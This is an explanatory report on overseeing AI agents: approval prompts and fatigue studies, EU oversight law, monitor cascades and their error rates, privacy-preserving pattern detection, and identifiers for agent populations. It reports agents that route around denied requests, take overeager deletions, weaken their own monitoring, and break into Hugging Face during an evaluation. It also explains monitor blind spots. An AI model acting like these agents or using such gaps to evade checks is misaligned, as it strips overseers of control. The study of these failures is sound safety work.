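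In May 2026 Singapore's government gathered AI developers, government safety institutes and academics to agree on how to manage the risks of agents. The participants accepted that people cannot approve each action when agents take many actions in a row. They asked for human decisions at defined points, which operators should choose by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Live monitoring and batch review would cover the other actions. Operators could relax the approval requirements as an agent proved reliable.

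### What Muse, Dots and Claude Duet ask about

The three best-known personal agents already ask for approval only at certain points, which differ between agents. Muse asks before sending emails and making purchases. Its users can grant lasting permissions for steps other than purchases and choose in the settings how often it checks in.

Duet has a stricter list of actions that need approval. It asks the user before it sends potentially sensitive messages, makes payments or deletes information, and NDTV Profit reports that it also asks before signing documents. The request shows the content and the recipients. Duet needs approval for every payment and new account, even when a background routine starts the action. It will not trade securities, move money between bank accounts or enter someone else's account even if the user approves. It needs explicit consent to share private details such as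 health information, but Help Net Security notes that an instruction to send them can count as consent.

Bonifacic quotes OpenAI's general statement that Dots start with built-in rules for when to act and when to ask, and that users can add their own. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports that neither the user's custom rules nor the dot can override the read-only restriction on research that nobody has requested.

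A sale in Toronto shows how a lasting permission can go wrong without any attack. In late September 2026 Matt Robb used Meta's AI agent Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reported that Muse agreed a price, shared Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that anyone was coming. Robb was out, although Muse's reply had suggested he was home, and the buyer left after waiting about 20 minutes. Meta was investigating, and at first nobody outside the company could tell whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Robb later said that a standing setting for Marketplace messages had let Muse arrange the pickup, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). He had expected Muse to ask him again before a visit, but the permission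 covered all replies, including one that invited a buyer to his home.

### Legal duties of oversight

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

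This duty does not apply yet. The EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some types of system and 2 August 2028 for others (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Even then it will cover only agents that count as high-risk, either because they are a safety component of certain regulated products or because they serve one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A workflow agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk because employment is a listed area, but a personal agent that books train tickets probably would not.

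Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap between the obligations of providers, the companies that build systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them. Providers must specify oversight measures, but the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to carry out the elaborate ones. Deployers must assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system and suspend it when risks arise. Gardhouse and colleagues' deeper objection is that Article 14 assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that someone can halt or reverse what it does. Both assumptions may be false for an agent that works faster than a person can read, or that sends things it cannot take back.

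Refusing a request may not stop an agent. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners handle permission requests, agents are designed to look for another path after a person denies a request. A user who refuses one command may therefore see a different command with the same effect a minute later, and could easily approve it if they answer requests one at a time without following the whole job.

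### Do people read the requests?

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each request as requests pile up. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since a careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were sensible. Anthropic based its conclusion that users became less diligent on how their behaviour changed over time. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble, which takes enough skill to notice when the agent is going off track. Anthropic expects this to work less well as users start running several agents at once.

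Properly testing whether people pay attention to approval requests requires including some they ought to refuse. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran such a test on 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent proposed 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. Some participants decided on every action. Others decided only on actions that a model referred to them, and the rest first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

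People who decided on everything approved 40% of the excessive actions. This slightly overstates the problem, because one of the seven excessive actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of 34 people approved and few would regret. Without it, the rate falls to 32%. People who had written rules did worse, approving 67% of the excessive actions that reached them, and their agent carried out more of these actions overall. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three arrangements.

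The experiment has limits. Nobody's own money or messages were at stake, and some people may have approved an extra because they would have wanted it. Yan also added later recruits to the rule-writing group, so the assignment was not fully random. A session of about 11 minutes is too short to show fatigue. Still, the experiment shows that people with fresh attention and a plain description in front of them approved about a third of the things they had not asked for.

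People can check harder and still not check the right thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 participants who oversaw AI agents that had left hidden defects in code. The participants ran tests and inspected output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied widely. An operator therefore learns little from asking users whether they feel in charge.

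Approval requests are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents working with files, and human review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode", to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

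All this makes a long run of approvals poor evidence of what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* attributes some approvals to habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, and warns tool makers not to treat repeated clicks on "allow" as a lasting instruction. For the same reason, when an agent is given more freedom because its supervisor approved everything it did, those approvals may reflect the supervisor's fatigue rather than the agent's reliability.

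### How much attention millions of agents need

Suppose a service has 10 million users, each agent asks for approval five times a day, and each answer takes ten seconds, slightly longer than the eight or so that Yan's participants needed. Answering would take 500 million seconds, or about 139,000 hours, of human attention every day. To have its own staff do this, a provider would need more than 17,000 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week, and they would be reading users' mail without knowing what the users wanted.

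Each user would spend only 50 seconds a day answering requests, so the quality of the answers is a bigger constraint than time. Five requests from each of 10 million agents make 50 million a day. If users should refuse one in a thousand but approved a third of those, about 17,000 bad actions would go ahead daily. The one in a thousand is a guess and the third comes from a simulation, but the result shows how a safeguard that works most of the time for each person can still fail thousands of times a day across a population. Many users would also be poor judges of the requests, like the office workers who cannot read Claude Cowork's commands.

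The calculation is different for a company with workflow agents, because one employee may answer for many of them. Managers call the number of subordinates one person can supervise the span of control. An employee who spends ten seconds on each request can decide 360 an hour, enough for 72 agents that each ask five times an hour. If each request takes five minutes to understand, the same employee can decide only 12 an hour, enough for two such agents but not three. Blycha and colleagues cite research by Zhu and colleagues which finds that the problem is worst when a task is easy to do but hard to check, as is much of the work that companies give to agents.

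Blycha and colleagues propose that the responsible person make most decisions in advance, as an investor does by setting the prices at which to buy and sell shares. Software would apply those decisions to each action and refer only unresolved cases to the person. If it referred too many, it would narrow the agent's authority or require a second approver. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own system, and they concede that it cannot control how well a person considers the cases referred to them. It would record the name of the person who gave each approval, which would establish who answers for a careless one but would not make such mistakes less likely.

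### What companies say they allow

Surveys by the technology site VentureBeat suggest that companies became more cautious in the summer of 2026. The surveys asked whether agents may change production systems, the live systems that a business and its customers depend on, after automated tests alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in July, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents either allowed some such changes or were working towards allowing them within a year. The figure fell to 56% in August, including 32% who already allowed them for specific low-risk agents or changes. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

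A 19-point drop in a month is suspiciously large, because company policy usually changes slowly. VentureBeat drew the two samples separately from its own readers and panel members, who chose to take part. The August sample had only 140 people, some from organisations with no autonomous agents, and included more people with the final say on buying AI. The figure for those buyers also fell, from 88% to 61%, so the change in the mix does not explain the drop, but the surveys cannot establish a trend across the economy.

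In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents and AI features before release said that at least one had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers within the previous year. This is a reason for caution, but people had presumably approved many of those releases too, and the survey did not compare failure rates with and without human review.

### Fewer requests, for actions nobody can undo

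Most defenders of human approval now try to reduce fatigue by asking for approval less often. The agent goes ahead with anything a person can easily reverse, but needs approval for payments, messages to outsiders and deletions. Singapore's guidance for companies also lists high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour and any limits the user has set. The process sandbox in Claude Code cut approval requests by 84%.

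It is less certain that people judge the remaining 16 better. In Yan's experiment, participants who saw only the actions that a model had referred to them received 10 requests instead of 18, and approved 46% of the excessive ones, slightly more than people who saw everything. The session was too short for 18 requests to tire anyone, so this does not refute the case for fewer requests, but it suggests that a shorter list will not by itself make people strict. Some may even take being asked as a sign that the system is looking after them.

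A person or software also has to sort the actions. Yan built a classifier that used a language model to label tools by their consequences, and simulated a user who had forbidden a whole category. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. Some consequences depend on an action's content rather than its type. In Robb's keyboard sale, for example, replying to a buyer is harmless until the reply contains an address and a time. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests a modest improvement in which each request shows whether the user could recover from the action.

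When approval requests are rare, reviewers can become worse at handling them. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation: operators who seldom have to step in lose the skill and the knowledge of the situation that they need when they do. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to agents and conclude that extended use weakens the abilities that oversight depends on. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from chatbots. They recommend training reviewers to recognise fatigue, rotating them, and adding deliberate pauses at important points. An employer could do all of this, but the owner of a personal agent has nobody to rotate with. That owner is more likely to get relief from software that approves on their behalf, as Claude Code's automatic mode already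 does.

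## The view that automated monitors should watch the agents

The model that screens actions in Claude Code's automatic mode is an example of a monitor. People who rely mainly on monitors accept virtual machines and approval requests, but they point out that both work best when somebody has anticipated the danger. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that constraints assume an operator can predict failures, and that monitoring exists for the failures nobody predicts. For example, the network allowed Microsoft's repair agent to upload a screenshot to a public website, but a monitor that compared each action with the task might have flagged the upload.

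Monitors can also handle the volume of records from millions of agents, and a growing share of those records describe actions with consequences. Srikumar and Nguyen report that tools that change something, by editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use between November 2024 and February 2026. In March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Srikumar and Nguyen acknowledge that no mature system yet exists for monitoring agents at this scale.

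### From a log to a decision

Monitoring starts with a trace, the record of what an agent did in one run. A full trace contains every call to the model, every step of written reasoning, and every tool call with its result. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. Storing and processing full traces would cost too much, and parts of them belong to other companies. Srikumar and Nguyen advise firms to log less detail and focus mostly on the riskiest agents, watching one that checks loan applications much more closely than one that summarises meetings.

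They also recommend sampling, which network engineers have long used when they log one packet of data in a thousand. Sampling works well for estimating how common a problem is, but at that rate a single theft would have a 99.9% chance of going unrecorded. To stop individual actions, an operator needs a cheap check on every one of them.

The usual solution is a cascade, in which a fast model checks every tool call and a slower one examines those it flags. Suppose the freelance writer's agent reads the calendar, then tries to upload a bank statement to an unfamiliar site. The harness passes each call to a small, fast classifier, a model that only sorts cases into categories. The calendar request goes through at once. The classifier flags the upload, so a slower and more expensive model examines it alongside the writer's instructions. The harness then blocks the upload, asks the writer about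 it or ends the run. The provider's staff may review the case later.

A monitor, like a human reviewer, can check an action before or after it happens. Anthropic prefers to inspect web pages and other tool results live, because once hidden instructions have steered an agent into sending out data, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews their actions afterwards. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it. It raised none at the highest severity, the level for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but this is an easy test because employees are likely to report the most noticeable cases.

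### What a cascade costs

Suppose the cheap check costs *a* per case, the expensive check costs *b* per case, and the cheap check flags a share *f* of cases. Every case gets the cheap check and the flagged cases also get the expensive one, so the average cost per case is *a* + *f* × *b*. A cascade saves money if this is less than *b*, the cost per case of running the expensive check on everything.

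Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version added 23% to the computing cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade in which the cheap model cost about a third as much as the expensive one and flagged about 10% of traffic. The formula gives 0.33*b* + 0.10*b*, or 0.43*b*, which is less than half the cost of using the expensive model throughout.

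The cheap model accounted for 77% of that bill because it ran on everything, so halving its price would have saved 38%, while halving the share of flagged cases would have saved only about 12%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced it with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, which are numbers the main model already computes as it writes. For one openly available model, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of one), against roughly 8 billion for a small separate model. Anthropic's alignment researchers found that such probes perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

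With a probe, *a* is close to zero and the cost is roughly *f* × *b*. The probe flagged about 5.5% of Claude's traffic, so the cost fell to 0.055*b*, an eighth of the previous cascade's. The new system costs 3.5% as much as the first generation, which added 23%, so it adds about 0.8%, which Anthropic rounds to 1%. Part of the saving came from making the expensive model and the software around it more efficient.

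The cheaper system was also harder to break. People Anthropic paid to attack it found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. The cheaper system refused 0.05% of ordinary queries.

The 1% figure may not carry over to agents, though. These classifiers detect one narrow subject, while an agent's harmful action may look ordinary. Deleting a folder is right or wrong depending on what the user asked for, and a probe may not be able to distinguish the two cases. OpenAI estimates that its own wider monitoring will add around 20% to the computing power its models need, according to Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* (2026). Probes also require access to a model's activations, so a business that rents a model over the internet usually cannot build its own.

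### How well automatic mode works

Claude Code's auto mode uses a two-stage cascade to check the agent's actions, and Anthropic has published its error rates. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check. A classifier examines the remaining actions, such as running commands and fetching web pages. It first gives only a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model reasons step by step before making a final decision.

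| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Invented data thefts missed (1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step saves most of the harmless actions from being blocked but also lets more dangerous ones through. Overeager actions go beyond what the user wanted, such as deleting shared files after a vague request to tidy up. With only 52 such cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly labelled the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic has tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change so far has done more harm than good.

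The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of web pages and files. The agent therefore cannot argue to the classifier that an action is safe, and hidden instructions in a web page cannot reach the classifier directly. But the classifier may be unable to tell, for example, whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is about to cancel or made it up.

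A false alarm usually causes little disruption, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns control to the user, or ends the session if nobody is there. If every block stopped the agent, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would often interrupt long jobs.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while automatic mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been more careless in the study's environment than they would be with their own files, but carelessness alone would not easily explain such a large gap.

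Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing. In a separate test of prompt injection, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in automatic mode. But the same generation of models resisted nearly all attacks without the classifier, with a success rate of only 0.09%, so the test is weak evidence that the monitor helps.

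Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The reduction held for attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

A test with deliberately ambiguous requests gave a much less favourable result. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, automatic mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped and blocked 20% of the acceptable ones. Some of the dangerous actions never reached the classifier, but it missed 70% of those that did. The test covered only 253 actions, and another Claude model did most of the labelling, which people then verified.

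Automatic mode's miss rate may be 7% or 81%, depending mostly on how clearly the user has said what is allowed. Owners of personal agents often give vague instructions, such as "sort out my inbox", so a monitor for those agents may have a higher miss rate than one for programmers who name the file they want changed.

### Finding patterns across users without reading their conversations

Some abuse can't be seen in any single trace. Anthropic built Clio to look for patterns across conversations without having staff read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and another model removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information.

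Tamkin and colleagues tested the pipeline on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics. It put 94% into the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent each. At that price, covering one conversation a day from each of ten million users would cost about $4,900 a day, although an agent's trace is usually much longer than a chat.

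In one case Clio grouped requests from many accounts that were all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and banned them. Clio also helped Anthropic find errors in its other monitors, such as flagging CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missing translations of sexually explicit text.

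Clio cannot find a rare event, because one extreme case does not form a group. Its privacy protections depend on what it is used for. When Anthropic uses Clio to find rule-breakers, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights and has let outsiders use it. Researchers write a question, and Claude answers it for each conversation. In a pilot described in August 2026, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations without reading any. METR's came from Claude Code, so the method already works on agents' traces as well as chats. The pilot excluded business customers, and Anthropic manually reviewed every group before sharing it. If a question is badly worded, Claude can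 put conversations in the wrong category, and this is hard to notice when nobody can check the originals.

Clio's privacy protections are heuristic, meaning they work in tests but have no mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted medical details from up to 65% of the invented conversations they targeted in a local copy of Clio. Outside privacy auditors could not identify any user in the pilot, but Annamalai and colleagues doubt that the audit ruled out their kind of attack.

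A stronger protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that a published result would be almost equally likely whether or not any one record was in the data. *Urania* (2025) applied this to a pipeline like Clio's. Urania's guarantee covers only individual conversations, which is a poor fit for a personal agent that may hold hundreds of conversations a year with one person. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) protects everything one user contributes. The method limits each person's total influence on the result, adds noise to the totals and gives the model that writes the report only those noisy totals.

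This protection requires analysts to fix the list of topics beforehand, using other data. They can measure how common a known problem is, but they cannot discover an unknown one. Discovering unknown problems was a main reason for building Clio. Urania can still find new groups, but its guarantee does not cover each user's whole history, so for now an operator has to choose between the two.

Grouping does not protect the raw traces, which for a personal agent include the owner's mail and bank records. Srikumar and Nguyen want the industry to agree on a common trace format that specifies from the start what to log, who may read it and how long to keep it. Another option is to monitor on the user's machine, as Muse does by running its safety classifiers inside each user's VM. This keeps more of the data in one place, but a monitor that watches only one user cannot detect that a hundred accounts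 are doing the same suspicious thing.

### Stopping a long run without too many false alarms

A check on individual actions may also miss a run that goes wrong slowly, such as one in which an agent keeps repeating a failing command. Operators often limit the number of steps to prevent this, but the limit also stops slow runs that would have succeeded. If a monitor instead tests for trouble at every step, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, it will wrongly stop more than 99% of good runs over 500 steps.

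Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, offer a way to limit false alarms over the whole run. They first learn a simple rule from past runs, built from conditions such as "the agent repeated an action" and "the tool returned an error". At each step the rule either fires or does not. A score starts at 1, and at each step the software multiplies it by

e^(λX) / (1 − p + p·e^λ)

where X is 1 if the rule fires and 0 if it doesn't, p is a reference level for how often the rule fires in good runs, and λ sets how strongly each step moves the score. The software stops the run when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the risk of a false alarm that the operator accepts.

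In the experiment, p was 0.78, λ about 0.33 and α 0.01, so the score had to reach 100 to stop an agent. The score rises by about 6.5% each time the rule fires and falls by about 23% each time it doesn't. An agent that triggered the rule at every step would be stopped after 73 steps, but one step that doesn't trigger the rule cancels about four that do.

The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar. If the chance of the rule firing in a good run is never above 78%, the gambler breaks even or loses on average with each bet. The gambler then has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching $100, however long the game lasts. This limit covers the whole run, even if the operator checks the score at every step.

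Chen and colleagues tested the method on a coding agent built on a small model, using 180 programming tasks to learn the rule and 120 to evaluate it. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, which saved 34% of the tokens. The false alarm rate of 13.6% is higher than α because the design also allowed for about 10% of good runs to look bad by the rule's standard. Twenty-two good runs are too few to show whether the limit holds in practice.

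The mathematical guarantee also assumes that future runs resemble past ones, which may stop being true when the operator changes the model or an attacker makes a harmful run look normal. The experiment dealt with failed tasks, which are far more common than dangerous actions. The method is attractive for a large service mainly because the learned rule needs no extra model calls, so it could run on every agent.

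### Shared blind spots and missed warnings

Many safety researchers worry that a monitor built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes. In automatic mode, one Claude model judges the actions of another. If a misleading instruction convinces the agent that the user has authorised something, it might also convince the monitor.

One reply is to combine monitors that work in different ways. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe and a separate classifier on the same attacks, the two agreed less often than a pair of separate classifiers did, and together they caught more attacks than either did alone. This was true even though the probe uses the activations of the model it protects. But the attacks came from people trying to get weapons information, so the result is only weak evidence that the combination would catch a model hiding its intentions.

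Restricting what the monitor receives also helps, so automatic mode leaves out the agent's explanations. Other monitors examine the agent's written reasoning, because an action that looks harmless may follow from a plainly harmful plan. Anthropic regards the two approaches as complementary. But examining the reasoning works only while models reason in ordinary language, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt warned in Fortune (2026) that future models might not.

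Agents may also interfere with the monitor. In October 2026 OpenAI reported cases in which its own agents had weakened their monitoring. The best reply, from people who favour confinement, is that the monitor should run where the agent cannot reach it, as Microsoft's credential proxy does.

An alert helps only if someone acts on it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) cites OpenAI's own report, which says that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs and that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June. Fortune (2026) reported that staff learned of the breach about a week after it happened. People also have to be able to judge an alert. At Srikumar and Nguyen's bank, a reviewer has to decide whether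 an agent's decision about a client was defensible or discriminatory, which takes time and knowledge of banking.

Many companies have not settled who should monitor their AI. In a Cisco survey of 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering, published in October 2026 and reported by Infosecurity Magazine, 38% said their organisation had no clear owner for monitoring AI, and 42% said their main difficulty was that another team was responsible. Although 85% thought it important to be able to detect hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, only 58% said their organisation could do so effectively. Cisco owns Splunk, which sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in reporting a shortage of monitoring. But the respondents were rating their own organisations, so the 58% may well be too high.

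## The view that the agent population must be governed as a whole

Virtual machines, approval requests and most monitors deal with one agent at a time, but some harm arises only from what many agents do together. Suppose an energy supplier cuts its price slightly, and a million personal agents suggest switching to it on the same morning. The supplier cannot serve so many new customers and raises its price, so the agents move on to the next cheapest supplier, which then raises its price too. Every agent has stayed inside its virtual machine, every owner has approved a sensible switch, and a monitor reading any one trace would find nothing wrong. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this kind of loop.

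Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that developers test agents in isolation. An agent that passes such tests can still contribute to serious harm when it interacts with other agents. So far the evidence comes mostly from simpler software and from simulations. After German petrol stations adopted pricing software, margins rose by roughly 36% in local markets with two or three sellers, although the programs had no channel for agreeing on prices. In simulated fisheries and pastures, groups of language models with neutral instructions usually used up the shared resource quickly, even though a sustainable strategy was available. Reid and colleagues cite both results. Neither shows how personal agents would behave, because the petrol software was not a language model and the simulated fishers had no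 owners who could object to their actions.

Large numbers of agents can also cause trouble when no agent does anything wrong. Hammond and colleagues note that many institutions work only because people are limited in number and ability. A council's complaints office, for example, may cope because few residents bother to write a formal complaint. If every resident had an agent that could write one in seconds, the office might receive more valid complaints than its staff could read.

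How such problems can be handled depends on who governs the agents involved. A company that owns all the agents can change their rules. Companies that trade in one marketplace can agree to its operator's rules. On the open web, where one person's Muse may deal with a stranger's OpenClaw agent, nobody can impose rules, and Reid and colleagues expect governance there to depend on voluntary standards and public infrastructure. Many proposals would let people on the open web find out who owns each agent and what it did, as a well-run company already can with its own agents.

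### Identifiers and registries

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's actions that shows an agent was involved and, in stronger versions, which one. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), designers have to decide which actions carry the label, who can read it and how specific it is. For example, an agent's payments might carry a label that the bank can read but the shop cannot, while its web searches carry none. An attached "agent card" could list safety test results for the underlying system, the tools this particular agent can use and the people responsible for it.

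A model's name is not specific enough to identify an agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of two agents from the same release. They share a model hash, a fingerprint computed from the model's weights, so the hash can identify their group but cannot tell them apart. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes an identifier for each instance, much as each Boeing 747 can be identified individually, and says this is most needed when agents make payments or contact real people. Sub-agents need identifiers too, and *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes giving each its own, with a verifiable link back to the agent that started it.

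An agent's identifier makes someone accountable only if it can be traced to a person or company. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "identity binding" for checking who the user or operator is and linking that identity to the agent or its actions, as a vehicle registry links a licence plate to a driver. The identifier need not reveal that identity to everyone who sees it, just as a licence plate doesn't show the driver's name.

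An operator can make identifiers hard to fake by signing each request with a secret key, which adds a mark that only the key's holder can produce but anyone can check. The receiving website looks up the operator in a registry, then checks the mark and whether the identifier is still valid. Some identifiers are recognized only inside one company's systems. For these, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) recommends a way to map a global identifier to the local one, so that the agent's home system can confirm that the agent exists.

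Withdrawing an identifier is harder than issuing one. Without a central provider in touch with everyone who might check it, nobody can reliably announce that it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems avoid this problem by using credentials that expire quickly, which Reid and colleagues consider a poor fit for long-running agents.

### Fifty thousand booking requests

Imagine that a national park releases 2,000 camping pitches at nine in the morning, and that within ten minutes its website receives 50,000 booking requests from the agents of three companies. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

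Without identifiers, the park can tell requesters apart only by their internet addresses, accounts and timing. Addresses can change, and several users may share one. Requests that arrive faster than a person could type probably come from software, but the park can't see whose. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep software out, are unreliable. The park therefore doesn't know whether it has 50,000 hopeful campers or a few hundred touts. It can serve the fastest requests or block suspicious addresses, but blocking would also turn away the agents of honest users.

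With identifiers, it learns more as the requests carry more:

| Each request also carries | What the park learns | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The company's signature | 30,000 requests came from company A, 15,000 from B and 5,000 from C | Slow down or pause one company's agents and contact that company |
| The software version | 28,000 of A's requests came from a version released the night before | Ask A whether the update makes its agents repeat themselves |
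| An identifier for each agent | The requests came from 24,000 agents, and the other 26,000 were repeats | Count one request per agent |
| A nameless link to each user | 20,000 users have one agent each, and another 100 have 40 each | Count one request per person |

Linking agents to users makes the largest difference. If the park drew lots among agents, the 100 users with 40 agents each would hold 4,000 of the 24,000 entries and win about 333 pitches. If it drew lots among users instead, they would win about 10. The park doesn't need anyone's name to do this. However, one person could still enter once through each of the three companies unless the companies' identifiers were tied to the same proof of identity. The park also wouldn't learn whether an attacker had hijacked an agent, because the agent's identifier would still be valid.

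A tout could also remove the identifier and have the agent pose as a human visitor. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate channel with simpler pages or higher limits, and setting stricter limits on the channel for people. In an emergency, the park could close the agent channel while people kept booking. In 2025 they warned that it could be urgent to encourage the use of agent channels, because agents might soon use ordinary websites well enough not to need them. Muse already browses ordinary websites for its users.

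### Shared records and unlabelled agents

An identifier shows which agent sent a request but not what led to it. An investigator needs the agents' traces to find that out, and when two companies' agents deal with each other, each company holds only its own agent's traces. Srikumar and Nguyen want a common trace format that would record which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. An investigator could then at least read the two companies' traces side by side.

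Suppose the park's agent cancels the writer's pitch because the deposit missed the "deadline", which the park's agent took to mean noon and the writer's agent took to mean the end of the day. Reid and colleagues propose that companies in a shared marketplace use common identities, keep a joint log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and sign the records of what their own agents did. A signature stops a company from quietly changing its account later, though it does not prove that an action happened.

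An agent without a label may still be traceable. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting a canary, a distinctive piece of text, where the agent will read it. The agent's vendor can then search its records for the canary and find the account. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to avoid them. For hostile users, the paper proposes canaries that survive paraphrasing, so that filtering them out also makes the agent worse at its task. The method needs no advance registration, but it needs the vendor to cooperate, and an agent running entirely on someone's own computer may have no vendor.

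### Limits on how many agents one party runs

In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per known owner. Under those conditions, people can easily manipulate any system that treats the number of agents as a sign of trust or popularity, such as a review score.

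A provider can limit each account's agent copies, computing power and spending. A marketplace can set limits per verified person, but verification usually depends on official documents, phone numbers or bank cards and is hard to extend to everyone. Limiting the number of agents alone is not enough, because one fast agent can send as many requests as 40 slow ones.

Chan and colleagues note in their paper on visibility that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information about traders above a certain size so that it can add up their activity across accounts and brokers. A regulator could do the same for agents, ignoring most users and adding up the activity of the few who run thousands of them.

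### Shared warnings and varied models

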